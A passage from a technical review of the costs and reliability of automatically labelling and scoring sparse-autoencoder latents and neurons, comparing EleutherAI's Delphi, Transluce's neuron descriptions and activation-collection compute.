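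Embedding scoring is clearly worse than detection but costs less than a tenth as much. Its scores correlated with detection scores at 0.71 across 800 labels, so it could serve as a first filter. Running embedding scoring on a million latents for $500, then detection on only the higher-scoring half, would cost about $3,400 at the Llama prices above, compared with $5,880 for running detection on all of them. This filter would wrongly discard some good labels, particularly for latents that depend on a single word.

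Simulation is still much more expensive than fuzzing at current prices. On Claude Haiku 5.5, scoring a million latents on 100 excerpts each would cost about $2,100 at list price with fuzzing and about $73,000 with token-by-token simulation. Prefix caching lowers these costs to roughly $800 and $32,000. Most of the remaining simulation cost comes from the 46,700 output tokens per latent, which caching cannot reduce.

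### The July 2024 estimate

When EleutherAI announced the method, it estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against about $200,000 for earlier methods. The post's price table lists $3,400 for labelling a million latents with Claude and $2,540 for a scoring call with five excerpts. For 1.5 million latents, that comes to $8,910, close to the $8,500 estimate, which therefore seems to assume a score based on five excerpts.

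EleutherAI's experiments used 70 excerpts, or 14 calls, for each test. The table below repeats the calculation with that number. The post doesn't list a separate Llama price, so the Llama column uses the roughly $0.49 per million tokens that the $1,300 figure implies.

| For 1.5 million latents, July 2024 prices | Llama 3.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's estimate | $1,300 | $8,500 |
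| One label, 70 excerpts on one test | $8,800 | $58,400 |
| One label, 70 excerpts on each of two tests | $16,900 | $111,800 |

A score based on five excerpts would be of little use for judging a single label. If a scorer is right on a share p of excerpts, the standard error of its accuracy over m excerpts is

√( p(1 − p) / m )

For a label with a true accuracy of 0.75, the standard error of the score is 0.19 with five excerpts, 0.05 with 70 and 0.04 with 100. Typical labels score about 0.75 and random ones about 0.5, so an error of 0.19 is most of the difference between them. A random label would also get at least four out of five excerpts right 19% of the time. Five excerpts per latent are enough to estimate the average quality of labels across a large dictionary, but not to decide which labels to keep.

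The comparison with $200,000 also combines several changes. With Claude, labelling each latent and scoring it by detection on 70 excerpts costs about $58,000, less than a third of the old figure. The rest of the advertised saving comes from scoring fewer excerpts or using a cheaper model.

The new tests are still far cheaper than simulation when both use the same number of excerpts. EleutherAI's table lists $96,000 for simulating five excerpts for each of a million latents on Claude. That figure appears to contain an error. It is based on 1,598 output tokens per latent, but the post's other table gives 1,598 as the number of input tokens unique to each prompt and 74 as the number of output tokens. With 74 output tokens, the price is about $73,000, which is still 29 times the price of detection.

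A smaller problem affects the token count for scoring. According to the post, only 53 tokens of each scoring prompt are unique to that prompt, which is too few for a label and five excerpts of normal length. The later paper's figures imply about 255, which would make the full prompt about 9% longer than the post suggests. The recalculated totals are therefore slightly too low, if anything.

### Writing a label for a fiftieth of a cent

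Paulo and colleagues' figure of $200 for a million labels is also too low for the setup they describe. As calculated earlier, the 40 excerpts alone would cost over $430. Adding instructions of about 400 tokens, the length EleutherAI measured in 2024, brings the total to about $580, without counting the list of activation strengths.

The $200 figure fits the shorter prompts of July 2024, which had 566 tokens of excerpts and 30 tokens of output per label. At $0.34 per million tokens, a million labels would cost $203. The most likely explanation is that the figure comes from the older prompt and leaves out the repeated instructions.

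The error in the published labelling price hardly matters to anyone who also scores the labels, because scoring costs much more. Detection on 100 excerpts per latent with Llama costs $5,880 per million latents, ten times the corrected price of the labels and 29 times the published one. Paulo and colleagues' own experiments used 200 excerpts per latent and both detection and fuzzing, which comes to about $25,300 per million latents. For the 5.5 million latents in one large dictionary per layer of Gemma 2 9B, writing the labels would cost about $3,200 and scoring them this way about $139,000.

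Doubling the price of every label would raise that project's total cost by 2%, while halving the number of scoring excerpts would cut it by almost half.

### Processor time

The table converts EleutherAI's timings on one A6000 card into hours for a million latents. The software already reused the repeated part of each prompt.

| Step | Time per latent | A6000-hours per million latents |
|---|---|---|
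| Writing one label | 3.14 seconds | 870 |
| Scoring 5 excerpts | 4.29 seconds | 1,190 |
| Scoring 70 excerpts | 60 seconds | 16,700 |
| Scoring 100 excerpts | 86 seconds | 23,800 |
| One label and 100 scored excerpts | 89 seconds | 24,700 |

The same label and 100 excerpts use about 16,800 tokens per latent, which would cost $5,700 per million latents at Llama's price of $0.34 per million tokens. To match that, an A6000 would have to rent for about 23 cents an hour. The GPU hours behind that rental figure are an upper limit, however, because they assume the card processes one prompt at a time.

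Slow software can also leave a fast GPU mostly idle. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, ran the cheaper form of simulation with Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, a newer and much faster GPU. Processing 11,590 excerpts took 2 hours and 10 minutes, but the GPU was busy only 4.6% of the time on average, because the software extracted the 100 most likely alternatives for every token in the prompt and sorted through them on the CPU. At that rate, ten excerpts for each of a million latents would take about 1,870 hours. Chen points out that the software could avoid the delay by reading the probabilities of the eleven possible numbers directly.

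### Doubts about fuzzing

Fuzzing has the best agreement with human ratings, but two studies from 2026 found problems with it.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much a latent's score changes when something irrelevant changes. They reworded labels without changing the meaning, drew new random excerpts, switched between two explainers and used different bodies of text. Their measure was the intraclass correlation:

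ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

A value near 1 means that the scores mostly reflect differences between latents. Values below 0.5 count as poor.

When only the wording of the label changed, detection had an ICC of 0.82 on one subject model and 0.93 on the other, while fuzzing had 0.24 and 0.27. Fuzzing scores apparently depended a good deal on how a label was phrased, when they should depend on what it means. The team's version of fuzzing differs from EleutherAI's because it scores predictions for individual tokens and uses Google's Gemini Flash as the scorer, so the figures may not carry over exactly. Still, the 0.69 agreement with people came from one wording of each label, so this result is a reason to rely on it less.

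Redrawing the random excerpts made scores for individual latents unreliable on every test. Detection's ICC was only 0.18 and 0.07, and the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were much steadier. On the smaller subject model, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four varied bodies of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. Together, the choices in the scoring method accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of dictionary did. Averages over many latents are therefore more trustworthy than rankings of individual ones, and a small difference between two dictionaries means little unless the same method produced both scores.

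Chen looked at how the software builds the excerpts. Neuronpedia stores the results of many fuzzing tests, which it ran with a modified copy of Delphi's predecessor. In these tests, the software brackets only the more strongly active tokens in activating excerpts. In non-activating excerpts, it brackets a number of tokens equal to the average count of all active tokens, rounded up. Non-activating excerpts therefore have more bracketed tokens, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating excerpts.

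A simple rule can exploit this without using the label or the text. It counts the bracketed tokens and rejects every excerpt whose count matches the number used for non-activating ones. On 1,001 stored tests of GPT-2 latents, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. The rule requires knowing the number in advance, but a version that doesn't still got 0.905. Delphi itself has a similar flaw. Chen rebuilt its sampling code and found that it always brackets the 25th of the 32 tokens in non-activating excerpts, but does so in only 4.3% of activating ones. A rule based on that token alone has a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

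The scorers do not seem to have relied on the difference in brackets. When Chen gave both kinds of excerpt the same pattern of brackets, the balanced accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by just 0.001. Llama also scored only 0.51 with Paulo and colleagues' random labels, whereas a scorer that relied on the brackets would have done well with any label. This flaw has therefore probably not inflated existing fuzzing scores from Llama.

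The risk is greater for anyone who wants to save money by training a small scorer on such data. Chen trained a model with 22.7 million parameters to predict which tokens activate a latent, using Neuronpedia's stored excerpts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the truth, and the same model trained without labels reached 0.438. Most stored excerpts for that dictionary have the strongest activation exactly in the middle, so a trained model can partly learn that position instead of learning to use the label. Developers should test a small scorer with labels shuffled between latents before relying on it, which requires no new data.

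Chen also repeated one of the paper's comparisons. Paulo and colleagues had found that the larger of two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B scored slightly higher on fuzzing, 0.76 against 0.73. In Chen's test the larger one scored 0.025 lower, a difference within the margin of error.

### Scoring a latent before paying for a label

A low score can mean that the explainer wrote a bad label or that the latent has no clear pattern. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) separated these causes by testing unlabelled latents.

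In their main test, intruder detection, a model sees five excerpts with tokens in brackets. Four activate the latent about equally strongly, and the model has to find the one that doesn't activate it, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small subject model and got 65% right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent correlated with theirs at 0.84, compared with 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. The correlations for Claude and the larger Llama are higher than any for tests of labels, perhaps partly because people and models did the same task.

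The intruder test saves the cost of writing labels, but this is a small part of the total. Each call produces one answer about five excerpts, while a detection call produces five answers. Paulo and Belrose gave the models 50 to 100 prompts per latent. If an intruder prompt is about as long as a detection prompt, 50 of them take 42,500 tokens, 2.5 times as many as detection on 100 excerpts.

Their second test is far cheaper and needs no large model. An embedding model with 22 million parameters converts excerpts into vectors, and the software checks whether activating excerpts resemble each other more than they resemble non-activating ones. For an activating excerpt q, it computes

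Δ = (1/N) × ( Σ cos(q, e⁺ᵢ) − Σ cos(q, e⁻ᵢ) )

where e⁺ᵢ are N other activating excerpts, e⁻ᵢ are N non-activating ones and cos is the similarity in direction between two vectors. It does the same in reverse for a non-activating excerpt, and the results are combined into an AUROC. The scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.48. Like embedding scoring for labels, the method mostly misses latents that depend on one particular token, because the embedding model does not know what the brackets mean. It could help decide which latents to label first, but a project that used it to discard latents would lose many good ones.

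### Delphi since the paper

By April 2026, Delphi had reached version 0.1.3, and EleutherAI had moved the code for the paper's experiments to a separate branch. The library supports transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders. It can send prompts to commercial providers through OpenRouter or run a model on the user's own processors. The default explainer is still Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to four bits per parameter to save memory.

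The most important addition concerns the non-activating excerpts. Random ones are usually about something completely different from the activating ones, so even a vague label is enough to distinguish them. In 2024, when EleutherAI instead took the non-activating excerpts from the ten most similar latents, balanced accuracy on detection fell from over 80% to about chance. Part of the drop was an artefact, because similar latents are often active on the same text and EleutherAI had not removed the excerpts that activated both.

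Delphi can now search for difficult non-activating excerpts itself. A small embedding model converts the excerpts into vectors, and the FAISS search library finds non-activating excerpts that closely resemble activating ones. Huang and colleagues' results suggest the need for such excerpts, which expose labels that are too broad. Finding them this way requires no extra calls to a large model. Delphi can also store the vectors for later runs.

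When a user turns this option on, the explainer's prompt also includes some of the difficult excerpts. In EleutherAI's example settings, the prompt contains up to 15 activating and five non-activating excerpts. At 32 tokens each, they total up to 640 tokens, half as many as the 40 activating excerpts in the paper. The explainer can then avoid an overly broad label that the scorer would otherwise reject only after processing 100 more excerpts.

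## Transluce's 458,752 neurons: paying for many candidate labels

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Transluce, a non-profit research lab, labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. A cheap explainer wrote 25 labels for each neuron, and Transluce scored them all and kept the best. This cost about $0.046 per neuron. EleutherAI, by contrast, wrote one label per latent and spent most of the money on checking it.

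By labelling neurons, Transluce avoided having to train a dictionary first. Neurons in this model can be positive or negative, because each activation is a product:

activation = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

Here z is the vector that enters the block of neurons, and w₁ and w₂ are the neuron's weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron's activation can be too. For example, one neuron has its highest activations on phrases like "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest. Transluce therefore labelled the positive and negative directions of each neuron separately, for a total of 917,504 directions. A dictionary latent is normally zero or positive, so it needs only one label.

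### Twenty-five attempts at each label

The excerpts came from a million chat conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web text. Each was up to 95 tokens long, including a standard 30-token chat opening. For each attempt at a label, the explainer received 10 to 20 of the excerpts with the most extreme activations, and the most active tokens were marked with double curly brackets. Like Lee and colleagues, Transluce found that OpenAI's layout, which puts a number next to every token, led to worse labels.

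The excerpts change from one attempt to the next so that the explainer produces different labels. For one neuron, five attempts scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The highest-scoring label listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Two of the others described technical terms, and another mentioned stability and reliability. A project that paid for only one label would probably have ended up with a bad one.

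Labels scored lower when the prompt contained several worked examples instead of one, or when the explainer had to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes make the candidate labels too similar. Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because extra examples lowered the score even when the explainer wrote only one label.

### A simulator small enough to score them all

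Transluce scored each candidate by simulation, on 20 of the most activating excerpts and five random ones that the explainer had not received. With 25 candidates per direction, it had to score 625 excerpts per direction, or 573 million in total. By EleutherAI's figures, the cheaper form of simulation costs $360 per million excerpts with Llama 3.1 70B. At that price, scoring all the candidates would have cost about $206,000.

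Simulating activations from a prompt alone requires a large model. Transluce avoided both the large model and the long prompt by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which means training it further on examples of this one task. The fine-tuned model reads a label followed by an ordinary excerpt. At each token of the excerpt, it predicts the activation as a number from 0 to 10 instead of predicting the next token, so one pass gives a prediction for every token.

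A 95-token excerpt and its label take about 130 tokens in this form. In the prompted form, the excerpt alone would take about 380 tokens, and the instructions and examples would add about 875. The fine-tuned simulator thus processes about a tenth as many tokens, and it has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so each excerpt requires about one-eightieth of the computation.

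The simulator should be trained on accurate labels, but Transluce needed a simulator to find those, so it trained two. It trained the first on about 100,000 excerpts, each paired with a randomly chosen candidate label. It then used this rough simulator to pick the best candidate labels for 2,000 other neurons, and trained the final simulator on 20,000 excerpts paired with those labels.

The simulator produces one number per token, so it must split text into tokens the same way as the subject model. Transluce's software cannot score labels for a model that splits text differently, according to the notes to its code, *Neuron Descriptions Generation*. A project on another family of models would have to train its own simulator. Even within the same family, Li, Guo and colleagues trained a new simulator when they moved from neurons to dictionary latents in *Training Language Models to Explain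 Their Own Computations* (2025).

### The bill

Transluce reported 50,790,957,498 input tokens and 595,097,963 output tokens for writing the labels. The number of calls to the explainer was

458,752 neurons × 2 directions × 25 candidates = 22,937,600

which gives 2,214 input and 26 output tokens per call. This is plausible, since 15 excerpts of 95 tokens take up 1,425 tokens and leave about 800 for instructions and brackets.

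Writing the candidate labels cost $15,951.40. Prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens reproduce this figure to the cent. These are double the ordinary 2024 prices of GPT-4o mini, presumably because Transluce used a fine-tuned version of that model.

Scoring took 2,891 hours on Nvidia A100 processors and cost $5,174, or $1.79 an hour. That works out to 116 hours and $207 to score one candidate for every direction.

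| | Writing | Scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project | $15,951 | $5,174 | $21,125 |
| Per neuron | $0.035 | $0.011 | $0.046 |
| Per million directions, 25 candidates each | $17,400 | $5,600 | $23,000 |
| Per million candidates | $695 | $226 | $921 |

The per-direction price applies to a dictionary. The same treatment would have cost 2.3 cents per latent, or $23,000 per million latents.

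The bill doesn't include collecting the excerpts, which Transluce says takes about 64 hours on two A100s and produces 427 GB of data. At $1.79 per GPU-hour, that adds about $230, or 1% of the total.

### Why writing cost more than scoring

Writing labels accounted for about three quarters of Transluce's bill, but in EleutherAI's pipeline, scoring a label costs about ten times as much as writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, a 2025 paper that used EleutherAI's pipeline, reports a similar ratio, with $5 spent on writing labels for 540 latents and $45 on scoring them. The total is 9.3 cents per latent, four times what Transluce paid per direction for 25 candidate labels.

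The table compares Transluce's costs with those of detection on Llama 3.1 70B, using the prices Paulo and colleagues published. The price of writing labels includes the earlier correction.

| | EleutherAI | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a million labels | about $580 | $695 |
| Excerpts used to score each label | 100 | 25 |
| Scoring a million excerpts | $59 | $9 |
| Scoring cost per dollar spent on writing | $10 | $0.32 |

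The reversal comes from the lower cost of scoring. Writing a label cost about the same in both projects, but Transluce scored each label on a quarter as many excerpts and paid less than a sixth as much for each excerpt. The number of candidates, k, does not explain the reversal, because Transluce scored every candidate it wrote, so writing and scoring costs both grow in proportion to k.

The simulator processed as many as 54 billion tokens of scoring excerpts, slightly more than the explainer's entire input. But Transluce paid less than $0.10 per million of these tokens, compared with $0.30 per million for the explainer's input, because the simulator was a small model run on rented processors.

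Transluce could have saved money on writing labels in the same way. It also trained an explainer based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose labels scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini's. It used GPT-4o mini for the published labels because it was short of processors and could get the labels faster from OpenAI. If the Llama explainer had processed text at the simulator's speed, the same prompts would have cost roughly $3,800, plus the cost of generating the labels. Scoring might then have cost more than writing the labels again.

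### What more candidates and distillation buy

The best of several candidates improves quickly at first and then more slowly. Choi and colleagues found that its average score follows a power law, which can be written as

S(k) = S∞ − a × k^(−b)

where k is the number of candidates, S∞ is a ceiling that the score approaches, and a and b are positive constants. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50.

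But each additional candidate costs $921 per million latents at Transluce's prices, no matter how little it improves the result. If b were 0.5, for example, going from 25 to 100 candidates would halve the remaining distance to the ceiling and quadruple the cost. The constants differ between explainers, so a new project would have to fit its own curve. Transluce used 2,000 neurons to fit its curves, and 25 candidates for both directions of that many neurons cost about $92, which is little to spend on choosing k before labelling millions of latents.

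Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better or more expensive process, reduces the number of candidates needed. Transluce had the ordinary GPT-4o mini write 50 candidates for each direction of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the highest-scoring ones. The fine-tuned model still reads excerpts, but its labels are better on average. With 50 candidates, it matches the score the ordinary model would reach with about 150.

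Writing and scoring 150 ordinary candidates would cost about $86,000 per million latents, against $46,000 for 50 candidates from the distilled explainer. The saving is less than two thirds because the distilled explainer is a fine-tuned model, and its tokens cost twice as much. Producing its training labels took only about 200,000 calls, or roughly $70 for the writing at the ordinary price. Repeating the process to train the Llama explainer brought a much smaller improvement.

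Prefix caching could lower the price of candidates further, but Transluce's approach can't use it because each attempt has different excerpts. On Claude Haiku 5.5, writing 25 candidates from 25 different prompts would cost about $5,900 per million latents at list price, compared with about $1,100 if all 25 attempts shared one cached prompt. The candidates would be less varied, though, and it would take a small test to find out how much of the benefit of best-of-k remained.

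### Comparison with a human expert

To find out how good the labels were, Transluce had four experts describe a few neurons, then asked the highest-scoring expert, an author of the report, to label 100 more. The expert read the same excerpts as the explainer and could use the simulator to test and revise each label. This took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron, with an average of three attempts per neuron. Transluce then used new excerpts to score the expert's best label for each neuron and the best of the explainer's 25.

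The explainer's labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, with the explainer doing better on 75 of the 100 neurons. At the expert's speed, labelling all 917,504 directions would take about 55,000 hours, or 27 working years. To match Transluce's 2.3 cents per label, the expert would have to work for 38 cents an hour.

The explainer had an advantage in this comparison because it had 25 attempts and the expert had three. The simulator had also been trained on labels from a similar explainer, so it may have been better at using that style of label. Transluce checked this by using Llama 3.1 70B as an ordinary prompted simulator. The explainer still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, and did better on 65 of the 100 neurons. The evidence supports the claim that the labels are about as good as an expert's for predicting strong activations.

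The same labels scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, so scores from different simulators are not comparable. Transluce's scores are much higher than those OpenAI reported for GPT-2, but some of that difference comes from the simulator, the subject model and the text.

### Labels that suit the simulator better than the reader

Choosing the highest of 25 scores favours labels that scored well by chance on the excerpts used. This effect was small in a test on 100 neurons, where the chosen labels scored 0.04 lower on new excerpts.

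Scoring labels on new excerpts cannot reveal a flaw in the simulator itself. Choi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may teach the simulator associations between labels and activations that make no sense to people. Best-of-k would then favor labels that score well because of these associations, and a larger k would make the problem worse. The result with the prompted simulator is somewhat reassuring, but Transluce did not ask people whether they could predict activations from the labels.

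Later labels from the same pipeline give some reason for concern. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used the pipeline to label all 32,768 latents of a new kind of dictionary, but scored a random sample of only 400 when comparing dictionaries. One label combines full stops, legal or formal contexts, "circumstances of responsibility" and references to future events. The latent with this label was among the most active on 48 of 50 harmful requests that the subject model refused. Huang, Choi and colleagues took this as evidence that the model represents legal concerns when it refuses, but their example of such a request ends in a full stop, which the label also covers. A label this broad may help a simulator but leave a reader unsure what the latent represents.

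The labels also describe only the strongest activations, and 20 of the 25 scoring excerpts come from the same range. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest activations account for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect on the model. Transluce itself found neurons with labels about the Bible that were active on unrelated text. Taking excerpts from the whole range of activations would not lengthen the prompts, so fixing this limitation would add little to the cost of writing labels. As with OpenAI's scoring, five random excerpts are too few to expose most labels that are too broad.

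### Later explainers that learn from the selection

Transluce generated 25 candidate labels for every direction, even after distillation. More recent work tries to select among candidates only during training, so that the finished explainer needs to generate just one label per latent.

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first train an explainer on existing labels from Neuronpedia. The explainer reads a latent's vector instead of excerpts. It then writes several candidate labels for each of a set of new latents. Another model writes short texts that fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the latent's highest activation when the subject model reads those texts. The team then trains the explainer on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring labels using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better label relative to the worse one. The explainer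 therefore also learns from rejected candidates, whereas Transluce discarded them. The team then repeats the process with candidates from the improved explainer.

One latent was initially labelled "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the texts written from that label activated the latent. After two rounds, the label named the opening and closing tags for superscript, and all the texts written from it activated the latent. The table shows the average results of this test for two layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

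| Source of the labels | First layer tested | Second layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels, by GPT-4o mini | 34% | 28% |
| Neuronpedia labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 50% |
| SAEExplainer | 58% | 52% |

Most of the improvement over the default labels can therefore also come from a stronger explainer. The test resembles the score used in training, which gives SAEExplainer an advantage. That score also has a weakness, since a single activating text earns full marks. If a label lists many terms, the writing model can put them all into one text, and only one has to be right. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more computation than writing one label per latent.

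The training set can be small. Transluce's distilled explainer learned from about 4,000 winning labels, or 0.4% of the directions it went on to label. Li and colleagues trained an explainer on Neuronpedia labels and found that it reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the test, with only 0.8% of their training latents. The fully trained explainer scored 0.45 under simulation, slightly above the 0.43 of Neuronpedia's labels for the same latents. They also examined 100 of its labels that a judge model had rated as completely different from Neuronpedia's, and attributed about 44% of the disagreements to poor Neuronpedia labels and 27% to clear errors by the explainer. It may therefore be better to spend more on a few thousand carefully selected training labels than to keep paying for 25 candidates for every latent.

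Other researchers use the extra model calls to revise a label step by step. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent proposes several explanations for a latent, tests them on the subject model and refines them over multiple turns. Parkhamchuk and Payne's similar agent cost at least $0.39 per latent, 17 times as much as Transluce's 25 candidates. Each revision also has to wait for the previous test, whereas a project can generate all its best-of-k candidates at once and use batch discounts.

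## Collecting the activations: from 10 million tokens to a trillion-parameter model

Before an explainer can describe a latent, someone has to run text through the subject model and the dictionary to find passages that activate the latent. The cost depends on how much text it takes to find those passages, how much computation each token requires and how much of the activation data the software saves.

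### What to save

Each activation vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers. Google DeepMind saved such vectors to train Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million latents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the whole project saved about 20 PiB, or over 22,000 terabytes, and that 8 billion tokens took about 100 TiB for each place recorded in Gemma 2 9B. At that rate, 10 million tokens would take an estimated 140 GB for one layer.

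Storing vectors makes sense for training because researchers often train several dictionaries on the same ones. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again. Labelling an existing dictionary doesn't require stored vectors, because the software can run the encoder on each vector immediately, save the few nonzero latents and discard the vector.

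EleutherAI's Delphi library works this way. In the 131,072-latent dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues used, the average number of active latents per token ranges from 30 to 66, depending on the layer. Assuming 50, with four bytes each for the strength, the token's position and the latent's index, the estimated size is

10 million tokens × 50 activations × 12 bytes = 6 GB

This is about a twenty-third of the size of the raw vectors. Saving every latent, including the zeros, would take an estimated 5.2 TB.

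This estimate is close to a measured figure. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports about 12 GB of storage per layer for 24 million tokens, using transcoders with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. That is 500 bytes per token, or 5 GB per layer for 10 million tokens. However, the paper also gives the text's size as 40 MB, which is less than two characters per token, so the token count may be too high unless the file was compressed.

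Storing only the excerpts with the highest activations takes far less space. *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* describes a dataset covering all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3 8B. The software kept only the positions of the top 32 excerpts for each neuron and looked up the text afterwards. At eight bytes per entry, the list takes an estimated 120 MB, however long the text is. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for training and labelling transcoders whose latents can write to several layers. The library similarly keeps a list of top excerpts, which it updates in GPU memory as it processes the text.

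Paulo and colleagues found that using only the top excerpts produces labels that are too narrow. Golimblevskaia and colleagues instead divided each latent's activations into 20 bands and drew 100 excerpts, giving extra weight to bands with few activations. They found that this represents a latent more faithfully but takes a lot of memory.

A compromise would be to use a short trial run to set the bands, then count each latent's activations and keep a random sample of fixed size from every band. Storing 200 entries of 12 bytes for each latent in a dictionary of 131,072 would take an estimated 315 MB, regardless of the amount of text.

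### How much text a latent needs

A latent with firing rate f is active on about f × T of T tokens. To get n examples, the software therefore has to process about

T = n / f

tokens. Paulo and colleagues used 40 activating excerpts to label a latent and another 100 to score the label, so n is 140.

One latent in a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B is active on 0.169% of tokens, according to Neuronpedia. This latent makes words such as "model" and "models" more likely. Collecting 140 activations of it takes about 83,000 tokens (140 / 0.00169). For a latent that is active once in a million tokens, collecting the same number takes 140 million tokens.

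The average firing rate is the number of active latents per token divided by the dictionary size. With 50 active latents out of 131,072, it is 0.038%.

| Firing rate | Expected activations in 10 million tokens | Estimated tokens for 140 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.169%, the "model" latent | 16,900 | 83,000 |
| 0.038%, the average latent | 3,800 | 370,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 200 | 7 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 140 million |
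| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1.4 billion |

The formula gives an average, so a 95% chance of collecting 140 examples requires about 160 / f tokens. The formula also counts activations, while the explainer needs separate excerpts. If a latent is usually active on five tokens of the same passage, five activations yield only one excerpt, so collecting enough excerpts takes five times as much text.

By this calculation, the 10 million tokens that EleutherAI recommends as a minimum are plenty for an average latent, but many latents fire far less often than average.

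### Latents that never fire

Paulo and colleagues counted how many latents their 10 million tokens missed. They took the text from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web pages, and split it into 256-token passages. They then tried longer passages, a different text collection and a smaller dictionary. All the dictionaries were for Gemma 2 9B.

| Dictionary and text | Active about 200 times or fewer | Never active |
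|---|---|---|
| 131,072 latents, RedPajama-v2, 256-token passages | 30% | 15% |
| The same with 1,024-token passages | no figure | 5% |
| 131,072 latents, the Pile, 256-token passages | 15% | 1% |
| 16,384 latents, RedPajama-v2 | about 10% | no figure |

In the first row, about 20,000 latents per layer were never active. Over all 42 layers, that would be an estimated 830,000 latents that nobody could label from this text.

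Most of the missing latents are apparently not rare in general. The Pile, a mixed collection of text that more closely resembles the dictionary's training data, activated nearly all the latents even with short passages. Passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, also activated most of the missing ones, perhaps because some latents respond to patterns that only develop over a long passage. A project with many silent latents should therefore try different text and longer passages, neither of which adds much computation, before processing more of the same text.

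The smaller dictionary has better coverage partly because it has an eighth as many latents but a similar number active on each token, so each latent is active about eight times as often on average. Paulo and colleagues also suspect that the larger dictionary learned more latents specific to its training data.

The choice of text had little effect on label quality. Median detection accuracy was 0.76 with the Pile and 0.74 with RedPajama-v2. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared labels based on 24 million tokens with labels based on 2.3 billion. The larger set produced the best scores, but the smaller one was competitive. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they took only top-activating excerpts from the larger set and excerpts of all activation strengths from the smaller one. Still, it suggests that processing more text mainly helps to reach rare latents and improves labels for common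 ones only a little.

### Computation for the model and the encoder

Running text through a model with P parameters takes about 2 × P operations per token, since the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 16 billion operations per token, according to *PULSE* (2026), a paper on choosing worked examples for prompts.

The dictionary's encoder adds about 2 × d × M operations per token, where d is the length of the activation vector and M is the number of latents. It has to calculate a value for every latent to determine which are zero. The decoder can skip the zeros, and labelling doesn't need the decoder at all. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that when OpenAI optimised its training software to skip zeros, the encoder accounted for much of the remaining computation.

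With one dictionary on each of L layers, the total for T tokens is

operations = 2 × T × (P + L × d × M)

The encoders therefore use more compute than the subject model when the total number of latents, L × M, exceeds P / d. For Gemma 2 9B, the threshold is about 2.6 million latents.

| Subject model and dictionaries | Model, billion operations per token | Encoders, billion operations per token |
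|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one layer, 131,072 latents | 16 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, one layer, 131,072 latents | 18 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers, 5.5 million latents in total | 18 | 39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer, 1 million latents | 5.2 | 4.8 |

These estimates are for a model that runs to its last layer. If the only dictionary is at the middle layer, the software can stop there and save about half of the model's computation. For the 1-million-latent dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the encoder would then use nearly twice as much computation as the model.

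Actual speeds vary widely. The Llama 3 8B neuron project processed 4 million segments of 128 tokens in about 12 hours on one A100, which is about 11,900 tokens per second, or an estimated 60% of the processor's maximum speed. Golimblevskaia and colleagues took five hours on an A100 to process 24 million tokens with transcoders on every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and reached an estimated 3% of the maximum. Saving every layer's activations and processing single sentences may have slowed them.

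Running 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B with all 42 dictionaries would take an estimated 50 minutes at the faster rate and 17 hours at the slower one. At the $1.79 an hour that Transluce paid for A100s in 2024, the run would cost between $1.50 and $30. Even $30 is small compared with the $3,200 for writing the labels and the $139,000 for scoring them at EleutherAI's prices.

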